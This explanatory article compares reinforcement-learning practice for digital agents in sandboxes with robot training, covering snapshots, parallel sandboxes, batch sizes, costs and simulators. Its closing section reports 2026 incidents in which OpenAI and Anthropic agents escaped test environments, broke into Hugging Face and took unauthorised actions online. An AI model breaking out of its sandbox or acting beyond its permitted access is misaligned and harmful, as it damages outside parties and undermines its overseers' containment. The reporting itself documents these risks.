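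DeepSeek's system logs every command run in a sandbox, together with its result. If a more urgent job interrupts training, the sandbox stays as it is. When training resumes, the training program repeats its steps, and the system returns the stored result of each completed command instead of running it again. This saves time and avoids errors from commands that have a different effect when repeated, such as adding a line to a file. The log brings the training program back to the point the sandbox had reached. It doesn't return the sandbox to an earlier point, and Dong and colleagues note that DeepSeek's system doesn't do this for running sandboxes.

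*DeepSeek-V4* also makes the much stronger claim that the log allows "deterministic replay", which would reproduce any past session faithfully. If replay means running the commands again, everything they depend on would have to be the same as before, including the clock and anything they download.

### A task of 100 steps

An agent can save steps by resuming a task from a saved state after an error. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95, and a single error spoils the result. The expected number of steps depends on when the agent notices an error and how far back it has to go.

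If errors show only at the end, every attempt takes all 100 steps. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00592, so the agent needs 1/0.00592 ≈ 168.9 attempts on average, or about 16,900 steps.

If the agent notices each error immediately but has to start over, it still needs 168.9 attempts on average, but most of them are short. Every attempt includes step 1, reaches step 2 with probability 0.95, reaches step 3 with probability 0.95², and so on. The average length of an attempt is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/0.05 ≈ 19.9 steps. Multiplying this by 168.9 gives an average total of about 3,360 steps.

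If the agent can return to a snapshot taken just before the error, it repeats only the failed step. Each step takes 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053 tries on average, so the whole task takes about 105 tries.

| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors show at the end, restart | 16,900 | 5.7 million |
| Errors show at once, restart | 3,360 | 571,000 |
| Errors show at once, resume from snapshot | 105 | 211 |

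In the first two cases, the work required grows exponentially with the length of the task, while in the third it grows in proportion to the length. This holds even if errors don't show immediately. If the agent can check its work only after every ten steps, each attempt at a block succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, and the whole task takes about 167 steps.

The gain depends, however, on knowing where the attempt went wrong. An agent that learns of its failure only at the end has 100 snapshots and no way to choose between them. Any snapshot taken after the error contains it, so in this example the agent cannot succeed from there, while resuming from long before the error means repeating correct steps. If the agent knows only that the first half was right, it can resume from step 50. Each attempt from there succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, so the agent should expect to take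 about 650 more steps. That is far fewer than 16,900, but still six times as many as if it knew exactly where to resume.

The calculation also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A real agent may make the same mistake every time, as Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm did when it kept stopping above the cube.

### Local access in theory

RL researchers studied the value of returning to earlier states before language-model agents became common. In *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021) distinguish three ways a learner can use its environment. With *random access*, it can ask a simulator what would happen in any state. With *local access*, it can return to states it has already visited, which they note "can be implemented with checkpointing" (saving snapshots). With *online access*, it can only continue from its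 current state until the attempt ends and a new one begins.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, prove that local access can make an enormous difference. They consider tasks of H steps. For each step h, let Q*ₕ(s, a) be the total reward that the learner would get by taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. They make two assumptions:

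- Q*ₕ(s, a) = ⟨φₕ(s, a), θₕ⟩. Here φₕ(s, a) is a list of d known features of the state and action, and θₕ is a list of d unknown weights. Even if the task has an astronomical number of states, the learner has to find only H lists of d numbers.
- In every state, the best action is better than any worse one by at least Δ, the *sub-optimality gap*.

Even under these assumptions, learning can be hard for a learner that always has to start afresh. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and others that some tasks of this kind need at least min{exp(Ω(d)), exp(Ω(H))} samples, where a sample is one step of experience. This lower bound grows exponentially with d or H, whichever is smaller, and it holds for any algorithm, even if Δ stays large.

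Li and colleagues then let the learner return to any state it has visited in the current episode and continue from there, as a player does with a saved video game. The number of samples their algorithm needs grows only polynomially in d, H, 1/Δ and 1/ε, where ε is how far the average result may fall short of the best possible, and doesn't depend on the number of states and actions. The algorithm starts with optimistic estimates of Q*, which lead it to try actions it has little data on. It uses Δ to decide whether to go back to a state and learn more there. It goes back only occasionally, since with a fixed budget every repeated visit leaves fewer samples for new episodes.

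This exponential gap has a different cause from the one in the 100-step example, where the agent can already pick the right actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Here the learner still has to find out which actions are good, and it benefits from trying several of them from the same state.

Local access also isn't enough without the right assumptions. Li and colleagues point out that without the gap Δ, some of these tasks need exponentially many samples even with random access. The assumption about features is also far from how language models work. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier proofs of a benefit covered various linear cases, and almost nothing was known about large problems that call for neural networks.

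For neural networks, the evidence that returning to earlier states helps comes more from experiments than from theory. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) gives the example of Go-Explore, which returned to earlier states and achieved record results on several Atari games that are hard to explore. The paper also notes that most RL algorithms don't use this ability, called local access, even in a simulator, and instead learn as they would in the real world, where they can't go back.

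### Resuming long programming tasks

SPROUT tests this idea on long programming tasks. Liu and colleagues run each attempt in its own virtual machine and take a copy-on-write snapshot of the whole disk after every turn. They don't need to save the contents of memory because they forbid background processes. Each command has to finish before the next one starts, so nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, and any state that lasts is on the disk. This keeps the snapshots small, but it means an agent can't leave a database running from one turn to the next.

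After a failed attempt, the grader reports diagnostics, such as which tests failed. The model that made the attempt reads them, works out what went wrong and decides which of its work to keep. It chooses up to four snapshots, writes the first turn of a continuation from each, then carries on from there without further help. If none of the continuations passes, the model gets one more round of up to three continuations.

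DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks with a three-hour limit per attempt. In the table, a task counts as solved under "four fresh attempts" if at least one of the four passes. The last column compares how many tokens the two methods used.

| Model | One attempt | Four fresh attempts | SPROUT | SPROUT's tokens, as a share of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |
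| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 48% |

The token comparison somewhat overstates SPROUT's advantage. The alternative makes four fresh attempts at every task, including those that the model solved the first time, whereas SPROUT returns only to tasks that failed. For Kimi K3, four attempts at every task used 4.6 billion tokens and SPROUT used 1.5 billion. If the three extra attempts had been limited to failed tasks, the total would have been at most about 2.1 billion, assuming that those attempts were of average length. SPROUT would still use about 30% fewer tokens and solve more tasks, but much of the reported saving comes from not repeating tasks that the model had already solved.

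SPROUT also uses the grader's diagnostics, which the fresh attempts don't have, so Liu and colleagues say that their results don't measure what an agent can do unassisted. In their tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate fell from 85.8% to 53.1% when the model was told only that it had failed. It fell to 49.6% when the model returned to a snapshot without a newly written first turn. Both rates are well below the 68.1% for four fresh attempts. These versions tried fewer continuations than the full method, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that snapshots are of little use to an agent that doesn't know where to return and what to change.

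Learning from each failure in turn also worked better than trying many continuations at once. With at most eight continuations per task, Luna solved 76.1% of the tasks when it planned all eight together and 91.2% when it planned them one at a time. The second approach used fewer tokens, but each continuation has to wait for the previous one to finish.

Snapshots also help in training when attempts rarely succeed. The standard method here, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group if every attempt fails. In the 100-step example, 95% of groups of eight attempts that start from the first step would contain no success.

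Liu and colleagues replaced the eight fresh attempts with two fresh ones and three continuations from each. If both fresh attempts failed, the model used the diagnostics to choose where to resume and what to do first, but its training examples did not include the diagnostics. The researchers wrote the advice as one of the model's own turns. They had first considered giving it as a message from outside, but the model tended to recite such messages and quote test names from them.

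They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 tasks with each method and then tested it in the usual way, without snapshots or hints.

| | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Time per training step | n/a | 3.77 h | 2.28 h |

SPROUT did better than GRPO on all three tests and took 39.5% less time per step. But GRPO is a weak comparison because it made the model worse on two of the three. SPROUT solved only about four more DeepSWE tasks than the untrained model. Its results on the other two tests are more convincing.

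Chai and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that use screens and buttons, without relying on a grader's diagnostics. They save snapshots while a stronger model completes each task, then ask a weaker model for N possible next actions at each snapshot. They measure disagreement as the chance that two of these answers, picked at random, differ. If nⱼ of the answers choose action j, this is D = 1 − Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1)/(N(N − 1)). They train on snapshots where D is above 0.45. With eight answers, D is 0.57 for an even split between two actions and 0.25 for a seven-to-one split, so they would train only on the first.

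Training begins with single decisions at these points. Once the model can solve part of a task, it practises from a snapshot near the end, and the starting point moves earlier each time it succeeds in more than three-quarters of its attempts. This is very close to what Bricken had in mind. Chai and colleagues report that the method reduced the number of environment steps by 56–61% compared with GRPO and gave better results. It needs a stronger model that can already do the task, so it doesn't help with tasks that no model can yet complete.

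### Where restoration falls short

A network connection has two ends, and a snapshot usually contains only one of them. By the time a developer restores the snapshot, the computer at the other end may have closed the connection or continued past the saved point. Dong and colleagues found that copying a process with open connections left some of them half-open and made programs fail. They solved this by using a separate program, excluded from the snapshots, to hold the agent's connections to the language model. Restoring a sandbox also doesn't undo changes the agent has made on someone else's computer, because the snapshot doesn't include that computer.

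Timing causes other problems. When a program is restored, the clock may have jumped forward or a login may have expired. Restoring the display is especially difficult. In *OS-Wizard*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected examples of agents using specialised scientific software. They couldn't reliably restore the state of the virtual graphics card from a snapshot, so they switched to a different kind of virtual display. They also saved only some of the states and reached the others by replaying actions from the nearest snapshot. They checked each replayed step by comparing the screen with an earlier screenshot, and tried again up to ten times if the two didn't look alike. For programs whose content changes with time or the network, they accepted a looser match.

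None of these methods proves that a restored state is equivalent to the original. Two screens can look the same while the programs behind them differ. Dong and colleagues ran 61 checks on their file system, covering cases such as files that were open or deleted when the system was restored, and all of them passed. This is good evidence that the file system works, but it doesn't prove that every program will behave the same after a restore. SPROUT's snapshots are easier to trust because it bans background processes, which leaves much less state to restore incorrectly. For training, a small mismatch probably does little harm if it is rare and doesn't affect the score.

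### Putting a robot's scene back

A robot's table has no equivalent of a snapshot. A camera can record roughly where the objects are, and a person or the robot can put them back in nearly the same places. But a cable will bend a little differently each time, and any scratches the robot has made on a part will remain. In RL terms, a real robot has online access and only approximate local access.

Recreating a scene by hand only imitates restoring a saved state, but it can still be useful. Ankile and colleagues start attempts from earlier failures, which serves the same purpose as SPROUT's return to the point of an error, but an operator has to set up each scene. The robot also can't copy the scene to try different actions from the same state. Once it has tried one way of seating the cable, the cable has moved, and someone has to put it back before the robot can try another.

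When an agent makes eight continuations from one snapshot, nearly all the difference between their scores comes from what the agent did. If a robot makes eight attempts and someone rebuilds the scene each time, part of the difference comes from how the objects happened to lie, so the robot will probably need more attempts to find out which action was better. A simulator removes this problem, since developers can save and restore a simulated scene exactly, but the robot then learns in a scene that only approximates the real one.

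## Copies and parallel attempts

A developer who has saved a digital task's starting state can run the task on thousands of computers at once. A robotics lab that wants more attempts per hour has to buy more robots and find people to look after them. Even for digital tasks, though, some of the waiting in RL takes just as long no matter how many copies run.

### What developers can copy

In both fields, developers can copy the trained policy, a file of numbers that gives every machine that loads it the same skills. Cursor, which makes programming tools, does this with a model of about a trillion parameters, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). After each training step, Cursor sends the new version to computers in the United States and Europe. One step changes the model so little that the compressed difference is only a few gigabytes. In robotics, *Learning from Fleet Experience*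 (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that pool their attempts to train a shared policy and receive new versions as they work.

The files on a disk can be copied exactly, but a robot and its surroundings can't. Two robots of the same model have slightly different cameras and joints, their parts wear at different rates, and nobody can lay a shirt on two tables in exactly the same folds. A policy that works on one robot may therefore do worse on another, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* tests its policies on robots held out from training.

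Some variation between robots is useful, since a policy trained on many slightly different robots is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Developers of digital agents add variety for the same reason. DeepSeek (2026) describes training the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash inside several agent programs so that its skills carry over from one to another.

Digital copies also diverge once they start running, much as replayed commands do. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to timing, background activity and replies from other computers. Competition for shared processor cores can also slow tasks that depend on speed, such as games with a time limit per move. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek measured a 45.2% slowdown in such tasks, which better scheduling reduced to 17.3%.

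Attempts at the same task also differ because the model picks each word at random from the likely ones. Training relies on this variation, because with GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Small rounding differences can send the same word through different parts of the network during practice and during training. Cursor records which parts the model used during practice and reuses them during training.

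Developers can control most of these differences, or at least measure them. They have much less control over how a cable bends.

### Sandboxes by the hundred thousand

One unit of DSec, the DeepSeek system that Huang and colleagues describe, has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with a peak of about 380,000 at once. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes, and the system can start more than 5,000 per second. According to DeepSeek, training V4.1 later raised demand to "millions of concurrent sandbox instances" across all its units. Cursor runs every attempt in its own virtual machine and manages hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster.

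Many sandboxes can share one machine because each is idle most of the time, while the language model chooses the agent's next action. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average. One machine has held 3,200 *containers*, which are light sandboxes that share an operating system kernel.

Few of these sandboxes are copies of one another. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 102,171 different workspaces, each with its own project files and software. Within a job, the typical container image (the stored disk from which a sandbox starts) was used for only three sandboxes. Running at this scale therefore depends as much on having many different tasks as on copying. Building that many environments by hand would be impractical, so DeepSeek has agents build them and then checks their quality.

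Robot fleets are much smaller. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google, 2016) reports that between 6 and 14 robot arms made over 800,000 grasps in two months. DeepSeek's unit starts that many sandboxes in under seven hours.

Newer fleets practise harder tasks. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that last three to five minutes. A single policy trained on all eight reached an average success rate of 95% and improved most on the long tasks. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* practised tasks such as assembling a stool and folding clothes. People first gave demonstrations and corrections. The robots then acted without human control, but operators still reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

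At 94 seconds per attempt, as in Ankile and colleagues' cable session, those 96 robots would make about 3,700 attempts an hour. DeepSeek's unit starts about 125,000 sandboxes an hour, roughly 34 times as many, although not all of those sandboxes are for training.

The need for human attention is harder to reduce. Fang and colleagues' single arm needed a person about once every 12 minutes. At that rate, a fleet of 96 arms would need someone about every 7.5 seconds. More robots mean more work resetting scenes, while extra sandboxes start from the same stored files without anyone's help.

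### Why copies don't shorten a long attempt

Running more copies allows more attempts at once, but it doesn't shorten the two-hour attempts that worried Patel in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. If training takes 1,000 successive rounds of these attempts, the rounds take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, regardless of the number of copies.

Developers can loosen this constraint in several ways. The simplest relies on speed, since a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent less time. In DeepSeek's system, the median sandbox lasts 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 for small virtual machines. At 17.4 minutes each, 1,000 rounds would take about 12 days.

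That figure is too optimistic because a round that waits for every attempt lasts as long as the slowest one. One in a hundred of DeepSeek's sandboxes lasts more than three hours. In a batch of 256 independent attempts with the same spread, the chance that at least one takes that long is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Rounds of three hours would bring the total to 125 days, longer than Patel's two-hour attempts imply. A training step with GRPO took even longer in the SPROUT experiments, at 3.77 hours.

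The hardest tasks also need long attempts. DeepSeek tested its model on FrontierSWE v2, a set of difficult programming tasks, with time limits of 1 to 20 hours. A single agent averaged 10.5% after one hour and 28.2% after 20. If a model needed 1,000 successive 20-hour rounds to learn such tasks, the attempts would take more than two years.

DeepSeek also tried dividing each attempt among a team of agents. The training reward penalised the longest chain of sequential steps, which encourages agents to work at the same time. Teams averaged 13.5% after one hour and 32.9% after 20 hours. They did better than a single agent but still needed many hours. On another set of tasks, ProgramBench, teams reached 30.0% in eight hours, compared with 20.4% for single agents. These results compare the best team set-ups DeepSeek found with the best available single agents, and DeepSeek calls them preliminary.

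### Learning before every attempt has finished

Developers can also train the model *asynchronously*, without waiting for a whole round of attempts to finish. They keep a fixed number of attempts running, replace completed attempts with new ones, and update the model whenever enough have finished.

Suppose 10,000 two-hour attempts are running at staggered times. About 5,000 finish every hour. If each update uses 1,000 of them, the model gets an update every 12 minutes, and 1,000 updates take about 200 hours, or just over eight days instead of 83. But the model has changed ten times between the start and end of each attempt. In general:

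> **Updates during one attempt** ≈ attempts running at once ÷ attempts used per update

Training therefore runs ten times as fast, but the oldest parts of each attempt come from a model ten versions old. The standard calculation assumes the attempts come from the current model. Old attempts show what worked for a model that made different mistakes, so relying on them too heavily can change the current model in the wrong direction.

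DeepSeek and Cursor both accept some data from older versions of the model but try to limit it. DeepSeek caps the share of this data and ignores words that a much older version produced. Cursor switches to the new model in the middle of attempts, so the later parts are more up to date.

In asynchronous training, short attempts finish first and dominate the early updates, so DeepSeek can discard some of them to keep the model from learning to be too brief. Launching several extra batches of attempts at the beginning made DeepSeek's training measurements swing severely, while waiting for all the attempts at one task before starting another caused stalls. DeepSeek now counts finished attempts individually, whatever task they belong to, and starts a new task as soon as enough have finished.

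Asynchronous training doesn't require a digital environment, and the 96-robot fleet uses it too. It also can't give the agent the result of any one attempt sooner. If the agent needs the result of one two-hour experiment before it can choose the next, it still has to wait two hours each time.

An agent can learn that lesson sooner from partial attempts. If it starts from a snapshot near the end of a task, as in Chai and colleagues' method, it may get a score within minutes. A grader can also score intermediate steps, if someone can tell which steps are good. When Cursor's model breaks a long attempt into stages and writes summaries between them, every stage receives the final score rather than a score of its own.

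Patel's argument therefore seems weak for ordinary software work, where agents are quick and attempts can run in parallel. It is stronger for tasks that take hours because the agent has to wait for something outside the computer.

### Ever larger batches

Another response is to run more attempts in each round and hope to need fewer rounds. This works at first. Each update relies on an estimate of how the policy should change, and the random error in an estimate from B independent attempts is proportional to 1/√B, so four times as many attempts halve the error. Once the estimate is nearly right, more attempts improve it little, and the policy still gets only one update before it needs new data.

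McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give an approximate formula for the number of rounds:

> S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

S_min is the number of rounds training would need even with unlimited attempts in each. B_crit is the *critical batch size*, beyond which larger batches help much less. The table uses invented values of 500 rounds for S_min and 1,000 attempts for B_crit, and assumes two-hour attempts and no overlap.

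| Attempts per round | Rounds needed | Time for attempts | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,500 | 458 days | 550,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 days | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 550 | 46 days | 5.5 million |
| 100,000 | 505 | 42 days | 50.5 million |

Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts per round saves more than a year and less than doubles the total number of attempts. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 saves under four days and multiplies the total by more than nine. Real values of B_crit vary widely and tend to be higher for noisier tasks. A robotics lab that makes 50 attempts per round is probably well below B_crit, so it would benefit more from each additional copy than would a company that already runs 100,000 sandboxes.

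Large batches are most useful when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing a success, while a batch of 5,000 has a more than 99% chance.

### The price of computing

Digital attempts need little human attention, but they still cost money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of one task in one training run. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

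> 64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If a company uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. The $15 is what customers paid for output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the income a company gives up by using its chips for training. This overstates the cost if the company couldn't have sold all that computing at full price. They forecast the 500,000 tokens for the following year. At the 100,000 they considered typical at the time, the cost would be $96 per run.

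All three work at Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they have an interest in a high estimate. They conclude that AI companies should soon spend thousands of dollars on each environment, but anyone can replace their assumptions and redo the calculation.

Their figure is equivalent to $7.50 per attempt. At that price, the second row of the batch table would cost $7.5 million and the last row about $379 million, so halving the time would multiply the bill by about 50. A robot attempt can cost less in some respects. If an operator earns $30 an hour, 94 seconds of attention costs about 80 cents, excluding the robot and its computing. The digital attempt usually covers a much longer piece of work, so this doesn't show that robots cost less to train, but it does show that the digital advantage lies more in calendar time and staffing than in the price of one attempt.

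Memory is another constraint. Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues point out that a batch of 256 sandboxes needs a terabyte at 4 gigabytes each. A sandbox keeps its memory while it waits for the model, even if its processor is idle. Their system lets copies share whatever memory they haven't changed, which reduced peak use by 26% to 43% compared with existing systems. On a test with shopping websites, an older copying method ran out of memory on a 256-gigabyte server. The researchers had to run it with smaller batches, and a pass through the tasks took 2.4 times as long as with their own system, partly because the older method also copies more slowly.

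The agent's own commands can also be slow, taking from seconds to minutes each. *BunshinRL* reduces this delay by restoring the saved result when an earlier attempt ran the same commands from the same starting point. For attempts likely to finish late, it also predicts the next command and runs it in a copy while the model is still generating its own. A wrong prediction does little harm because the system discards the copy.

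Together, the two methods shortened one pass through a set of desktop tasks from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes without changing the rewards. By the third pass, 65% of commands used a stored or predicted result. The share fell in the fifth pass because the model had changed and was issuing new commands. The tests used a small model and a single graphics processor (GPU), so the savings may differ at DeepSeek's scale.

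Starting and resetting sandboxes also takes time. *NitroBox*, a paper on a sandbox system built for RL, reports resets 24.6 times as fast as with Docker, a widely used container system. Replacing Docker shortened one training run by 30%, from 40.6 to 28.4 hours. Resets sped up far more than the run as a whole, so most of the remaining time must go to other work, such as running and updating the model.

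### Simulated robots

Robotics developers can also make exact copies, by training in a physics simulator, which calculates how a robot and the objects around it move. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran thousands of simulated legged robots on one GPU. Training a policy to walk took under four minutes on flat ground and 20 minutes on uneven ground, and the researchers then transferred the policy to a real robot. If all robot skills could be learned in simulation and transferred this way, exact copying would give digital agents no advantage.

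The difficulty is the *reality gap*, the loss of performance when a system trained in a simulator is used in the real world. A simulator may get friction slightly wrong, or treat a soft cable as stiffer than it is. Developers often vary such properties at random during training, so that the policy learns to handle a range that should include the real values. This works well for walking, but inserting a plug into a socket leaves less room for error. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds that people have to build the simulated objects and scenes by hand, and that the results often don't look or behave enough like the real world.

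They instead use a *learned world model*, a video model that takes the current camera view and a series of robot movements and generates the frames that should follow. The policy uses those frames to select its next movements, so it can train without a robot. The world model also predicts whether the attempt succeeds, which replaces the grader.

Existing video models often showed the robot succeeding when its gripper had narrowly missed. Liu, Bai and colleagues therefore trained their model on near misses as well as successes, with about 50 of each for a new task. The model's videos then showed the right outcome in 90% of tests on placing a real cup and 84% on pushing a real cube. Without near misses in the training data, accuracy on the real-world tests fell to 54%.

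They then trained the policy inside the world model, tested it on the real robot, and used those attempts to correct the world model before training again.

| Success on the real robot | Before RL | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Pushing a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The gains are large, but the first two columns come from only 30 physical trials per task, and a rate near 50% with that many trials has a standard error of about nine percentage points. In the first cycle, the policy also learned to sometimes move the gripper in front of the cube, because the world model was wrong about what would happen next. More computing inside the same world model would have reinforced this mistake, so the researchers needed new attempts on the real robot to correct it.

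An attempt in a world model takes roughly as long as one on a real robot. Generating 24 frames takes about six seconds on a machine with high-end GPUs, so a typical 220-frame attempt takes about a minute. A full training run took 25 to 35 hours. The saving comes from running attempts in batches without anyone resetting a scene. Beyond about 300 frames, the video becomes too blurred to use, which rules out longer tasks for now.

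By 2026, developers had narrowed the reality gap but not closed it. On tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, policies trained in the world model succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, about as often as policies trained in the benchmark's own simulator. On the real robot they succeeded about half the time. The policies were also much worse at the real tasks before RL, so the difference doesn't measure the gap cleanly. But developers would have little reason to run 96 real robots, with people resetting every scene, if simulators could already teach the same skills.

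Programming agents often avoid this problem because their practice environment runs the same operating system, libraries and tests as the real job. Cursor also keeps a second copy of its online services for training, so the model practises with almost the same tools that customers use. Cursor can do this because it owns those services. Developers have to build imitations of websites and services that belong to others, and these imitations can have their own reality gap.

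## Wear, damage and danger

A robot that misses a socket may bend the plug, while a digital agent that deletes the wrong files has usually ruined only a copy. Digital practice therefore seems safer as well as faster, although in 2026 agents being trained or tested reached real systems outside their practice environments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training.

### What failure costs a robot

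Every attempt wears a robot's motors, gears and cables a little, even if it succeeds. Failures can do sudden damage, for example when a gripper pushes too hard against a table. Wear also affects learning. A loose joint responds differently to the same command, so a policy can perform worse even though its parameters haven't changed.

Few studies seem to measure wear on robots. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, write that every attempt on a real robot uses up "time and hardware life", but they report no failure rate or repair costs. Telrandhe and Sharma come closer by recording how far the arm's joints travel. Under their feasibility rule, the joints together made roughly 1,500 full turns an hour. Predicting repairs from that figure would also require knowing how many turns a hobby servo lasts.

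Durability varies between robots. Gupta and colleagues' hand was built to last more than 100 hours. Google's grasping arms averaged between 57,000 and 133,000 grasps each, but those figures don't show how many parts wore out.

As with resets, people's time probably matters more than the price of the broken part. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a robot breaks a $500 part once in 5,000 attempts, and the repair takes one person four hours. The part adds only 10 cents to the cost of each attempt. But a fleet of 96 such robots, together making 3,700 attempts an hour, would break a part about every 80 minutes and keep about three technicians busy around the clock.

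A heavy arm can also injure someone. The risk is greatest when people come close, which operators often have to do to reset scenes and retrieve objects. A robot that works beside people has to move slowly and gently enough not to hurt them. A faster one needs a fence and has to stop whenever someone goes inside. If it needs help every 12 minutes, as Fang and colleagues' arm did, those stops take up a noticeable part of the day.

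### Exploring within limits

The risk of damage also limits what a robot can try. RL depends on exploration, which often means adding random variation to the policy's actions. A programming agent can try a nonsensical command in a sandbox, but a robot that moves randomly near a socket may break the plug. Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the robot maker AgiBot, call free exploration "far too costly on real robots".

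Their method, BEE, learns from the moments when a person takes over. It stores both the movement that the VLA model proposed and the person's correction. A small network then learns to predict how a person would correct each part of a proposed movement, and how much such corrections vary. If a movement has D parts, the software measures its distance from the predicted correction as:

> ρ = (1/D) × Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

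aᵢ is part i of the movement the policy chooses, hᵢ is the predicted correction, and σᵢ is the predicted spread of people's corrections. The policy is trained to choose movements with a high estimated value while keeping ρ below a fixed limit.

Suppose people always move a plug sideways to nearly the same place, with a spread of 1 millimetre, but vary in how high they lift it, with a spread of 10 millimetres. A movement 5 millimetres away from the predicted correction adds 25 to the sum if it is off sideways but only 0.25 if it is off vertically. The robot can therefore experiment with the height but hardly at all with the sideways position.

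Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with the RL Token method of Xu and colleagues, giving both the same amount of practice on each task.

| Task | Success before RL | Success with RL Token | Success with BEE | Human intervention rate, RL Token | Human intervention rate, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
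| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

On the charger task, practice with RL Token made the robot worse at first, and it needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7%. Tighter limits on exploration can therefore reduce the number of attempts needed as well as protect hardware, provided that people's corrections point in the right direction.

However, BEE doesn't make practice safe. When ρ exceeds the limit, training increases a penalty, but nothing blocks the movement. A person still has to watch and take over, and did so a lot on the cloth task. Zhao and colleagues don't measure how much damage the limits prevented.

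### A crash in a sandbox

Digital agents break their environments too. DeepSeek reports that its agents are notorious for deleting essential programs, damaging system files and removing the whole file system. If an agent crashes its environment, the system counts the attempt as a failure and sends the training program a separate signal about the crash. The agent can learn from the mistake, and the next attempt begins with an intact copy of the environment. A robotics lab could hardly afford to replace a robot arm thousands of times to teach it caution.

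The computers used to train digital agents can also develop hardware faults. Cursor continuously checks its training machines and replaces faulty ones with spares while training continues. Its practice environments and other services went down partly or completely many times without stopping training.

A crash can still end other agents' attempts if it brings down the kernel their containers share. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek describe an agent that accidentally crashed the kernel when an ordinary file search triggered a bug. Another agent filled tens of gigabytes of storage by running a command with endless output. Failures in shared services can also make agents fail tasks for reasons unrelated to their actions, which gives the model false feedback.

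Stronger isolation contains such accidents, but fewer environments fit on each machine. One of DeepSeek's machines has held up to 3,200 containers, compared with up to 800 small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. The two limits come from different workloads, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to the capacity lost to stronger isolation.

### Practice that reached real systems

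This damage can spread beyond the developer's own computers only if an agent is connected to the internet, either because the task requires it or because the isolation fails.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had run the models without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay in the test environment. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

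OpenAI reported in August that its models had also acted on real systems during tests by other organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access to make the conditions closer to a real attacker's. Irregular, a security-testing company, had meant to keep its tests offline but misconfigured them. Anthropic's agents also took unauthorised action on the internet during testing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

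On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

That number isn't a rate per attempt, and the rate could be extremely low. But developers run so many attempts that even a very low rate matters. One DeepSeek unit runs 3 million sandboxes a day. At that volume, an event with a one-in-10-million chance per sandbox would happen about every three days.

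### The cost of stopping

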